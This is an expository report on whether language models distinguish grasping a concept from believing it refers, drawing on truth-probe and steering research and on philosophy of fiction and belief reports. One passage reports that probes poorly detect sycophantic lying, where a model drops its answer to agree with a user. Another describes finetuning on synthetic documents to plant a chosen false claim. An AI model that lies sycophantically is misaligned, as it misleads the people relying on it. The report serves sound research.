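# Whether Language Models Separate Understanding a Concept from Believing That It Refers

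## The question and the tools used to study it

The luminiferous aether was the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. It does not exist, and Einstein (1905) called it "superfluous" in the paper that introduced special relativity, but a historian of physics can still understand the concept thoroughly. Janssen and Stachel (2004), in *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, call the aether a "hypothetical medium" and work out what properties it would have needed. Light waves are transverse (they oscillate sideways to their line of travel), so an aether that worked mechanically could not be a gas or a fluid. It had to be an elastic solid, and a very rigid one, given the speed of light. But the earth could hardly move through a rigid solid without disturbing it, and mainly for that reason George Gabriel Stokes proposed in the 1840s that the earth drags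 the aether along. This reasoning about the aether is sound whether or not the aether exists.

People can understand a concept without believing that it refers to anything, as they do when they follow a novel, argue from a premise they reject or explain a friend's religion. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, also write competently about the aether and Sherlock Holmes. It is not obvious whether they separate having a concept from believing that it refers to something, because they learn from text that includes physics papers, novels and lies. Researchers have looked for an answer both inside the models and in what the models write.

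### Four sentences about Sherlock Holmes

In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as a recombinable element of thought. Someone with the concepts of birds and of flying can think that birds fly, and can reuse either concept in other thoughts. Shea distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the information a person holds about the thing. A historian, for example, has a rich conception of the aether. Shea also says that concepts refer to things in the world. This fits "bird" better than "aether", since people can evidently use a concept in thought even when it refers to nothing.

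The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between a representation, such as a name, and an object or property. For example, "Paris" refers to a city. "Phlogiston", the name of a substance that early chemists thought was released by burning, is an empty term, which is a meaningful name or noun that refers to nothing. "Sherlock Holmes" is another, although some philosophers hold that the name refers to an abstract character.

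To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief differs from supposing or imagining in its effects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true and to rely on it in further reasoning. In this report, "commitment" means treating a claim as true of the real world, so that one reasons and acts on it. Saying that something is committed to a claim leaves open whether it has beliefs in the full human sense.

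A frame is a story, a supposition or another person's outlook within which someone puts a sentence forward. A sentence has truth in a frame when it is correct by that story, supposition or outlook, whether or not it is correct of the real world. Four sentences show how the pieces fit:

- "Holmes lived in Baker Street."
- "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street."
- "Anna believes Holmes lived in Baker Street."
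- "Holmes existed."

A competent reader accepts "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as a quiz answer but rejects it as a claim about the former residents of a London street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes the same contrast for "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective". It offers the promising explanation that people who hear the sentence as true hear it as short for one that begins "In the Holmes stories". The longer sentence "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" is a true claim about real books, though philosophers disagree over what exactly makes it true.

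If Anna takes the Sherlock Holmes stories for biography, a reader can accept the sentence "Anna believes Holmes lived in Baker Street" and remain sure that Holmes never existed. The sentence is a de dicto report, which gives someone's belief in that person's own terms without committing the reporter to those terms referring to anything. A de re report, such as "Anna believes of the man in that photograph that he lived in Baker Street", says that someone believes something about a particular existing thing, which the reporter picks out in the reporter's own terms. Anyone who makes that report is committed to the man's existence.

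The reader rejects "Holmes existed". Holmes did exist within the stories, but people seldom use the sentence in that sense, because when they ask whether someone existed, they usually mean in the real world.

### What a language model learns to do

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network receives a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal settings to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

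Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compared three prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". For a human reader, these answers concern the real world, an invented world and the wording of a nursery rhyme, but the model does the same thing each time, producing a likely continuation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that training models to do this typically teaches them to imitate text whether or not it is correct.

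True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a network that registers which kind of text it is processing will predict the rest better. This is a reason to doubt Shanahan's conclusion that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether the word sequences it predicts are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then learned over a longer period to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Experiments on pretrained models showed the same pattern. Internal states can therefore track truth, at least in some settings. This result does not refute Shanahan's other claim, that a bare model does not have beliefs, properly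 speaking, because it has no access to a world against which to check its words.

The argument from prediction also applies to fiction. Once a passage has put Holmes in Baker Street, mentions of Watson and a violin become more likely, and mentions of a wife in Cairo become less likely. To predict a detective story well, a network must track what is true in the story, just as it must track what a crank believes to predict the crank's writing. Training to predict text therefore encourages a network to track what is true within a frame. It is much less clear how far it also encourages the network to mark which frames describe the real world, which is why the question is still open.

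This first training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further, on example dialogues and on ratings of its replies, until it answers as a helpful assistant. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. One variety, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, for instance that Holmes was a real Londoner.

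The assistant is a persona, a character whose voice the model produces. Shanahan described a simple way to create one without further training. The system places a hidden introduction before the user's question, presenting "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the base model continues the script. If a chat model writes that Holmes never existed, the denial is primarily a line that suits the character. It is hard to tell from that line whether anything in the model apart from the script marks Holmes as unreal, which is one reason to study the computation behind it.

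### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are its activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B and took its main readings from layer 33. Each list in this model holds 8,192 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. If the points for true statements lie mostly to one side and those for false statements to the other, the direction from the false side to the true side is called a truth direction.

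Burns and colleagues reported such a direction in December 2022, having found it without labelling which statements were true. They wrote out each yes–no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. To remove the trace of the answer word, they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. They then searched for a direction that gave the two answers to each question probabilities that added up to one but were not both one half. Across the five models that had not been trained on the test data, this method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. In a further test, relevant to frames, they placed a run of wrong answers at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy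 of the reading from its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

In October 2023 Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took up a simpler recipe, which uses statements whose truth the researcher already knows. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, here truth, from activations. To build theirs, they averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

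direction = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)

This example uses invented activations of two numbers each, and its training set is the four statements about Paris and iron below. The activations of the two true statements average (5, 2), and those of the two false statements average (1, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction, (4, −1). To score a statement, we subtract the midpoint between the two averages, (3, 2.5), from its activation, multiply each number in the result by the matching number in the direction, and add the products. A positive score means the activation is on the true side of the midpoint.

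| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | 5.5 |
| Iron is a metal | (6, 3) | 11.5 |
| Paris is in Peru | (0, 2) | −11.5 |
| Iron is a gas | (2, 4) | −5.5 |
| Holmes lived in Baker Street | (4, 3) | 3.5 |
| Holmes existed | (2, 3) | −4.5 |

In this made-up case, the probe classifies "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as true and "Holmes existed" as false. The first classification does not establish that the model takes Holmes for a historical person. "Paris is in France" is true of the world, correct in nearly every story that mentions Paris, and widely believed, so a probe trained on sentences like it may have learned to detect any of the three. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from related features such as being commonly believed.

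They did test one rival explanation, that the probe merely detects probable text. Probable text is often true, but after "The city of Paris is not in" the most likely country is still France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability differ.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 5 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −3, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a figure well under 0.5 means the probe ranks statements backwards. The probes of Ying and colleagues scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind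 they were trained on. Probes trained on plain statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

### Changing activations to see what follows

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers have to intervene in the computation to show that the model uses that information.

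One method is to copy activations from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements about cities, each correctly labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for it to label: "The city of Chicago is in Canada." In a second run they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time, each from a single token at a single layer, and measured how far each copy moved the model from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the final position, just before the model's answer. They interpreted the activations around the full stop as a summary of whether the statement was true, and placed their probes there. One could use the same method with Holmes, by copying the full-stop activation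 from "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" into a run on "Holmes lived in Baker Street" and checking whether the model's answer changes.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations during a single run and watches the output. In the two-number example, adding (4, −1) to the average false statement, (1, 3), gives (5, 2), the average true statement. Marks and Tegmark derived directions from statements about cities and their negations, then applied them to statements about what Spanish words mean. On their scale, 0 is no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85 when added to turn false into true and 0.97 when subtracted to turn true into false. A direction fitted by logistic regression, another standard way of training a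 probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, though it classified the Spanish statements about as well. So a direction can accurately separate true statements from false ones and still have a relatively weak effect on what the model writes.

The steering result of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it appears. A direction trained only to separate probable from improbable text reached 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, possibly because truth and probability almost coincide for those Spanish statements.

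### Three testable questions

With these tools, we can divide the question about Holmes and the aether into three that experiments can address. The first is whether the model encodes truth in a frame. If it does, something in its activations should distinguish "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" from the same sentence with Cairo in place of Baker Street. It should also distinguish whether "Anna believes Holmes lived in Baker Street" follows a passage in which Anna says he did or one in which she scoffs at the idea.

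A model could do all that without marking anything as real. To encode real-world truth as well, it would need a direction along which "Holmes existed" and the bare "Holmes lived in Baker Street" fall on the false side while "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" falls on the true side, even in the middle of a Holmes story. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that a premise in the prompt can affect in two ways how likely a model takes a later sentence to be true. The model may treat the premise as true because the text asserts it, or it may weigh the premise by its own estimate of the premise's truth. For ordinary premises the two often give the same result, so a good test needs premises that the text asserts but that the model should encode as false if it encodes real-world truth at all.

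The last question is whether the model's encoding of real-world truth guides what it does. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help trace Sherlock Holmes's living descendants. If the assistant's behavior depends on its encoding that Holmes never existed, it should tell the user that he has no descendants, and altering that encoding should make it try to find them. A probe can detect an encoding that has no such effect on behavior. Ying and colleagues found directions that track truth across every kind of statement they tried, but steering along the most general of them made the model's answers slightly worse.

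## Philosophical accounts of fiction and of reported belief

### How "Holmes does not exist" can be true

"Holmes does not exist" is true, and anyone who knows the stories understands it. But it is puzzling on a simple view of names, which holds that a name contributes only the thing it names to a sentence. On that view, "Paris is large" is about Paris and is true because Paris is large. If "Holmes" names nothing, then "Holmes does not exist" is not about anything, and it is hard to see how it makes a claim. If "Holmes" names something, then there is such a thing, and the sentence looks false.

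The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional entities* (2011) divides philosophical approaches to fiction into eliminativist ones, which explain away any apparent reference to fictional things, and realist ones, which grant fictional things some kind of reality.

Bertrand Russell supplied the classic eliminativist method in his 1905 paper *On Denoting*. He took "The present king of France is bald" to make three claims: that France now has a king, that it has only one, and that he is bald. France has no king, so the sentence is false, but it is perfectly meaningful. Russell treated "Apollo" similarly, as short for a description such as "the sun-god". Suppose that "Holmes" is short for "the detective who lived at 221B Baker Street and solved these cases", and write D(x) for "x fits that description". "Holmes exists" then becomes:

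∃x (D(x) ∧ ∀y (D(y) → y = x))

In words, exactly one thing fits the description. To say that Holmes does not exist is to deny this, and the denial is true because nobody fits the description. The rewritten sentence contains no name, so nothing has to exist for a name to refer to.

Saul Kripke objected, in the 1970 lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, that fitting the description does not make someone Holmes. Suppose historians found a Victorian detective, unknown to Arthur Conan Doyle, who happened to live at that address and solve just those cases. Russell's formula would make "Holmes existed" true, but Doyle was not writing about this man, and Holmes would still be fictional. Conversely, scholars can hold that the prophet Jonah was a real person while rejecting nearly everything the Bible says about him.

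According to Kripke, a name refers through a history of use that leads back to someone naming a particular thing. The history of "Holmes" leads back only to Doyle, who pretended to name someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke argued in 1973 that writing fiction involves pretence, and he used the point against the view that names are short for descriptions. Physicists used "aether" in earnest, and the term is empty because they were mistaken in thinking that aether existed.

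Kripke's account has trouble with "Holmes does not exist", the sentence that started the puzzle. If a name contributes only the thing it names, an empty name contributes nothing, so there is no complete claim that Holmes exists for the sentence to deny. Kripke tentatively suggested that the sentence means that there is no true proposition that Holmes exists. But this paraphrase still contains the empty name, and it is not obvious what the name contributes there.

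Realists such as Peter van Inwagen and Amie Thomasson hold that Sherlock Holmes is an abstract object. Thomasson adds that Conan Doyle created Holmes by writing the stories, much as a legislature creates a law. Kripke also held that some uses of fictional names refer to such abstract characters. The best evidence for them comes from sentences such as "Conan Doyle created Holmes" and "Holmes is more famous than any real detective". Both are true, but not as claims about what happens in the stories, where Conan Doyle creates nobody. An abstract object cannot smoke a pipe, so realists distinguish the properties Holmes has, such as fame, from those the stories ascribe to him, such as being a detective.

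The main objection to realism about fictional characters is that it makes "Holmes does not exist" false. Realists usually reply that people who say this mean that there was never any such person. That is a fair account of what people mean, but it does not take the sentence at face value, and the realists' argument for abstract characters depended on taking "Conan Doyle created Holmes" at face value.

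### What is true in a story

Russell's analysis also makes "Holmes was a detective living in London" and "Holmes was a short-order cook living in Paris" false for the same reason, though only the second contradicts the stories. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong could separate them because he allowed true statements about objects that do not exist. The American philosopher David Lewis preferred to read such sentences as starting with a silent "In the stories", as a chapter in *Alexius Meinong, the shepherd of non-being* (2015) describes. The prefix alone does not explain what makes a sentence with it true.

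A claim can appear in a story's text without being true in the story, because narrators can lie or go mad, and much is true in a story that its author never mentions. A workable definition of truth in a story has to keep the actual facts that fit the story and drop those that do not. The Sherlock Holmes stories, together with the fact that London is the capital of Great Britain, imply that Holmes lived in the capital. But it is also a fact that no famous detective called Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, and adding that to the stories produces a contradiction. Truth in a story therefore cannot be defined as whatever follows logically from what the story states together with all the actual facts.

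Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, did this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Some worlds resemble the actual one more closely than others. His first analysis runs as follows:

"In story F, p" is true if and only if, among the worlds where someone tells F as known fact, some world where p holds is closer to the actual world than every world where p does not hold.

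Doyle only pretended to report facts, but in the worlds that matter for this definition, a Dr Watson really does report them. Lewis (1983) explained in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that this requirement answers Kripke's point about coincidence, because he treated the telling as part of the story. If someone happened to do everything Holmes does while Doyle went on inventing, Doyle's story would still not be a report of known facts.

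Suppose the stories never mention how many kidneys Holmes has. To find out how many he has in the stories, we compare three worlds in which Watson tells them as known fact. Holmes has two kidneys in the first world and one in the second. In the third he has none and survives by some unknown process. The third world is far from ours because it departs from human biology for no reason that the stories supply. The one-kidney world is harder to rule out, because some healthy people have one kidney. Still, it makes Holmes differ from almost everyone else, and the stories give no reason for that. If that counts as a difference from our world, the two-kidney world is closest, and in the stories Holmes has two kidneys. A critic could reply that one more person with one kidney hardly makes a world less like ours. Lewis's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves the weighing of similarities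 to judgement.

Some questions about Holmes have no answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, but not that his liver is of average size, because worlds where it is slightly larger are just as close. For the same reason, it is not true in the stories that his liver isn't of average size, although a real liver either is or is not.

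The first analysis counts too many real-world facts as true in a story. On this analysis, if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, then it is true in the Holmes stories that he did, though nobody has ever known it. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper, which cannot climb ropes. The closest worlds to ours are therefore ones in which Holmes got the case wrong, but in the story he gets it right.

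Lewis's second analysis replaces the actual facts with the beliefs that were overt in the author's community. A belief is overt when nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. "In story F, p" is true if, for every world w where all the overt beliefs are true, some world where F is told as known fact and p is true is closer to w than any world where F is told as known fact and p is not true.

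| Claim | First analysis (actual facts) | Second analysis (shared beliefs) |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes has a liver | True in the story | True in the story |
| Holmes's liver is of average size | Not true in the story | Not true in the story |
| Napoleon had 100,001 hairs at Austerlitz, supposing he did | True in the story | Not true in the story |
| Holmes is right about the snake | Not true in the story | True in the story |
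| God exists, in a Victorian novel silent on the matter | Depends on whether God exists | True in the story |

As the last row shows, the second analysis also has problems. It implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that leaves the question open, because Victorian England was openly theistic. It also implies that women are markedly inferior to men in many of those novels, because people then openly believed that they were. Neither analysis accounts well for genre. In a typical zombie story, zombies stumble rather than run, even if the author never mentions how they move, and neither biology nor common belief explains why. Lewis suggested that truths carry over from other stories, so a dragon can breathe fire in a story that never mentions it.

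Stories that contradict themselves need separate treatment, since no possible world matches them. Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Lewis proposed dividing such a fiction into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. It is then true in the stories that Watson has a shoulder wound, and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both. Lewis had earlier counted only what is true in every fragment, but he gave this up because it excludes claims that the text states outright. On his later view, two claims can each be true in a story without being true together, so people cannot always reason about a story as they would about the world.

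### Imagining without believing

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton uses children's games to explain what attitude readers take to what is true in fiction such as the Holmes stories. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, then a stump behind a bush makes it true in the game that a bear is hiding there, even if they haven't noticed the stump. Walton calls the stump a prop. A novel is also a prop, and a claim is true in it if readers should imagine it to be true, which doesn't require them to believe it.

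In *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), Gregory Currie argued that an author of fiction intends readers to make-believe the text, and to do so because they recognise that intention. He added that if the text is true, it must be true only by accident. His account separates fiction from fraud. The *Washington Post* reporter Janet Cooke largely invented her 1980 article "Jimmy's World", but she meant readers to believe it, so on Currie's view it was not fiction. A history of chemistry that explains phlogiston theory is not fiction either, although "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

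A writer can intend a text to produce both belief and imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, in which Harriet Beecher Stowe wanted readers to accept her remarks on slavery as important truths. Historical novels need many accurate facts to succeed. Currie treats most novels as patchworks of assertion and make-believe. Kathleen Stock argues instead that a reader can believe and imagine the same thing. A reader of *War and Peace* can believe that Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 and also imagine the invasion together with the actions of invented characters. Stock's view seems closer to how people read, since they do not stop imagining the story whenever it mentions a real event.

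Vivid non-fiction also complicates the distinction between believing and imagining. Walton accepts that William Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* may count as fiction in his sense, because it leads readers to imagine the events as well as believe in them. Derek Matravers goes further and argues that reading a gripping narrative is the same experience whether readers take it to be fact or fiction. If he is right, how absorbing the reading is cannot distinguish believing from imagining. The difference most plausibly lies in what people go on to infer and do.

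Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, proposed a mental mechanism for pretense. They began with observations of pretend play, including a tea party devised by the psychologist Alan Leslie. A child "fills" two empty toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back, then asks which cup is empty. Two-year-olds point to the cup the experimenter turned over, although both cups were empty throughout. The children have reasoned correctly from a premise they know to be false.

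According to Nichols and Stich, beliefs and pretences are representations in the same "code". The representation "this cup is full" has the same form and meaning whether a child believes it or only pretends it. The same inference system works on both, but the mind keeps pretences in a separate store, which Nichols and Stich call the Possible World Box. A "box" in their sense is a group of mental states that have similar causes and effects. These states need not be in the same part of the brain.

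To pretend, a person first puts a premise, such as "this banana is a telephone", into the Possible World Box. The person's existing beliefs also go in, except those that conflict with the premise. The mechanism that revises beliefs when someone learns something new also removes the conflicting ones. The pretender then infers what follows from the contents of the box. For example, a student pretending to be a cashier took $20 for an order of $4.85 and gave $15.15 in change, using ordinary arithmetic even though no sale was taking place. Further details, such as what a pretend customer orders, come from choice and from knowledge of how restaurants usually work.

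Because the conclusions stay in the Possible World Box, people do not come away believing that bananas are sometimes telephones. Nichols and Stich call this cognitive quarantine. Pretence still affects behavior because, on their account, the pretender forms a real belief about what would happen if the premise were true and has a real desire to behave somewhat like that. Nichols and Stich asked students to pretend that they were alone at night and had heard a suspicious noise in the basement. One student acted out the premise by dialling 911 on a working telephone, but her beliefs about her real surroundings led her to make sure the call did not go through.

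If this account is correct, the content of a representation does not by itself show whether someone believes it. "There is a burglar in the basement" could have exactly the same form in both stores. An observer would have to look at its effects, such as whether the person later remembers a burglary or lets the emergency call connect.

Separate storage is not enough for pretence, though. A sleepwalker who follows a dream while steering around the furniture uses representations of the dream world and the real room at once, but is not pretending. Leslie's theory adds that pretenders must mark the pretend representation as a representation, so that they do not take it for a description of the world. Critics reply that young children can pretend before they have any idea of what a representation is. Others doubt that pretence requires a separate store. Nichols and Stich already rely on ordinary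 beliefs about what would happen if the premise were true, and those beliefs may be enough to explain pretence.

### Reports of belief

Currie proposed another link between fiction and belief: a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's "fictional author" believes it. Readers construct this author as part of their make-believe and imagine him telling them the story as known fact. He is reliable, so when the narrator is a liar or a fool, readers go by what the fictional author believes instead. If Currie is right, "In the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" is a kind of belief report, and to understand it we need to know how belief reports work.

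Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, opened with an empty term. "Ctesias is hunting unicorns" cannot mean that there is some unicorn that Ctesias is hunting, because there are no unicorns. Quine added that their absence is not the only problem. "Ernest is hunting lions" has the same ambiguity, although there are plenty of lions. Ernest may be after one particular escaped lion, or he may be happy with any lion he finds. Quine then showed that belief has the same two readings:

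∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

In the upper sentence, "there is someone" comes before "Ralph believes", so there is a particular person whom Ralph suspects. In the lower sentence it comes after, so Ralph believes only that there are spies, as most people do. An expression's scope is the part of a sentence it governs, and these two sentences differ only in the scope of "there is someone". The upper sentence is a de re report, and the lower one is de dicto.

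Quine went on to show that the de re form is harder to make sense of than it looks. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a respected, grey-haired man at the beach, and believes that this man is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Ralph sincerely says, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy." It is hard to say whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, because the answer seems to depend on whether we describe Ortcutt as the man in the brown hat or as the man at the beach.

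In most sentences, two terms for the same thing are interchangeable. Suppose Ortcutt is both the man in the brown hat and the man seen at the beach. If the man in the brown hat is tall, so is the man seen at the beach. But swapping the terms after "Ralph believes that" can turn a truth into a falsehood. Quine called such positions referentially opaque. He treated a de re report, which attributes a belief about a particular object, as stating a relation between the believer, a property and that object. Ralph then believes spyhood of Ortcutt, however we describe Ortcutt. By the same method, Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine pointed out that this does not mean Ralph believes a contradiction, because Ralph has never put the two beliefs together.

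Quine generally allowed a step from "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy" to "Ralph believes of the man at the beach that he is not a spy". This step needs the extra premise that the term refers to something. "Holmes" is an empty term, so we cannot conclude from "Anna believes Holmes lived in Baker Street" that there is someone whom Anna believes to have lived there. Otherwise, her mistaken belief would be enough to guarantee that such a person existed.

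The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka explained why the de dicto report needs no such premise. His clause, from *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), treats belief in terms of possible worlds:

"a believes that p" is true if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what a believes.

Anna takes the Holmes stories for biography, so in every world compatible with her beliefs, a detective called Holmes lived in Baker Street. In some of those worlds he once visited Cairo and in others he never did, because she has no opinion about it. By Hintikka's clause, she believes that he lived in Baker Street, but believes neither that he visited Cairo nor that he did not. The actual world is not among these worlds, because Anna is wrong about Holmes. The truth of the report that she believes he lived in Baker Street therefore does not depend on whether anyone called Holmes really lived there.

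We check a de re report by starting in the actual world. "There is someone whom Anna believes to have lived in Baker Street" is true only if a particular actual person lived in Baker Street in every one of Anna's worlds. The two sentences about Ralph differ in the same way. Ralph believes that there are spies only if each of his worlds contains a spy, though it can be a different spy in each. There is someone whom he believes to be a spy only if the same actual person is a spy in all of them.

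Hintikka's clause also helps with a case of Quine's. Someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, but the sets of actual unicorns and griffins are both empty and therefore identical, so they cannot distinguish the two hunts. Quine concluded that an account in terms of properties would have to distinguish finding a unicorn from finding a griffin, although he thought properties obscure and preferred to speak of sentences that people believe to be true. With possible worlds, we can say that the first hunt succeeds in worlds where the hunter captures a unicorn, and the second in worlds where the hunter captures a griffin.

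Names are more difficult because, if Kripke is right that a name refers to the same thing in every possible world, a name that refers to nothing in the actual world refers to nothing in Anna's worlds either. A natural fix is to let "Holmes" refer, in each of her worlds, to whoever plays Holmes's part there. This brings back some of Russell's descriptions, but they specify only how Anna thinks of Holmes, not who Holmes would have to be.

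The best-known objection to Hintikka's clause is that it implies that everyone is a perfect logician. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so under the clause everyone believes every mathematical truth, including those nobody has proved yet. If a person's beliefs are inconsistent, no world is compatible with all of them, so the clause counts that person as believing every claim. Lewis's treatment of Watson's wound suggests dividing an inconsistent person's beliefs into consistent fragments and applying the clause to each.

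### Attributing a commitment without undertaking it

In *Reasoning and Representing*, Robert Brandom (1993) considers belief reports from the reporter's point of view. He describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of what each person is committed to. Speakers undertake a commitment when they assert something. They allow others to rely on the claim, and they owe a reason for it if challenged. Listeners attribute that commitment to the speaker, and can do so without undertaking it themselves.

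The score includes consequences that a speaker has not noticed. Someone who believes that Kant revered Hamann and that Hamann was the Magus of the North is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if they have never thought about it. Brandom distinguishes this sense of "believe" from the one in which people believe only what they would acknowledge. Hintikka's clause is a poor description of what people acknowledge but a better description of their commitments, because people are answerable for what follows from their claims.

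Brandom holds that to call a claim true is to endorse it. He applies this to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. When one person says that another knows something, the speaker attributes a commitment to the other person, accepts that this person is entitled to it, and undertakes the same commitment. Someone who reports only a belief need not endorse it. A speaker who says "Anna knows that Holmes lived in Baker Street" therefore makes the same mistake as Anna, while a speaker who says "Anna believes that Holmes lived in Baker Street" does not. The belief report still commits the speaker to the claim that Anna has this belief.

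In Brandom's main example, a prosecutor says in court, "The defense attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The defense attorney denies this and says he believes that the man who has just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that he has given the court ample evidence that this man is a pathological liar. They disagree about whether the witness is a liar, and the prosecutor has included his own opinion in his report of the defense attorney's belief. A fair version would be "The defense attorney claims of a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness." This puts the prosecutor's own commitment after "of" and the commitment he attributes to the defense attorney after "that."

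This leads Brandom to treat de re and de dicto as two ways of reporting a belief, not as two kinds of belief. He gives a rule for moving between them. If B would accept the claim that t is so-and-so, A can report, "B claims that t is so-and-so." If A also accepts that t is the same thing as u, A can report, "B claims of u that it is so-and-so", even if B has never heard of u. In Quine's story, we know that Ortcutt was the man in the brown hat, so we can report that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, even if Ralph doesn't know who the man was.

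Brandom argues that people need de re reports to learn from one another, which bears on whether understanding people requires sharing some of their commitments. He imagines a shaman who recommends a drink made from the bark of a certain tree to prevent malaria. A listener who can repeat this only in the shaman's terms may have no way to assess it. A listener who recognises the drink as quinine can report, "He believes of quinine that malaria can be prevented by drinking it", and can test this against what else they know about quinine. Similarly, when someone announces that the seventh god has just risen, a listener who learns that "the seventh god" refers to the sun can conclude that the sun has risen without accepting any of the theology.

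This kind of translation depends on finding something that the speaker's term refers to, as "the seventh god" turns out to refer to the sun. Anna's "Holmes" may refer to nothing. A realist could say that it refers to Doyle's abstract character and report that Anna believes of that character that it lived in Baker Street. But Anna believes that a man lived there, and she would not recognise her belief in that description. A reporter who thinks the name is empty can give only the de dicto report. That report still supports some useful inferences about Anna, though not about Holmes, for instance that she may go to Baker Street expecting to find Holmes's house.

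## What would count as a language model believing something

A researcher who finds a truth direction can report that a model encodes "Paris is in France" as true, but not that the model believes it. Whether the representation counts as a belief depends on its effects, as with pretence on Nichols and Stich's account. A sentence's activation could fall on the true side because the sentence is true in a story the model is continuing, or because of a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes.

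One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a scheme that pays forecasters for accuracy. Someone who announces probability x for rain receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. A person who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7, 75 cents from announcing 0.5 and 70 cents from announcing 1, so they can expect the most money by announcing what they believe. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

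### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for counting a language model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

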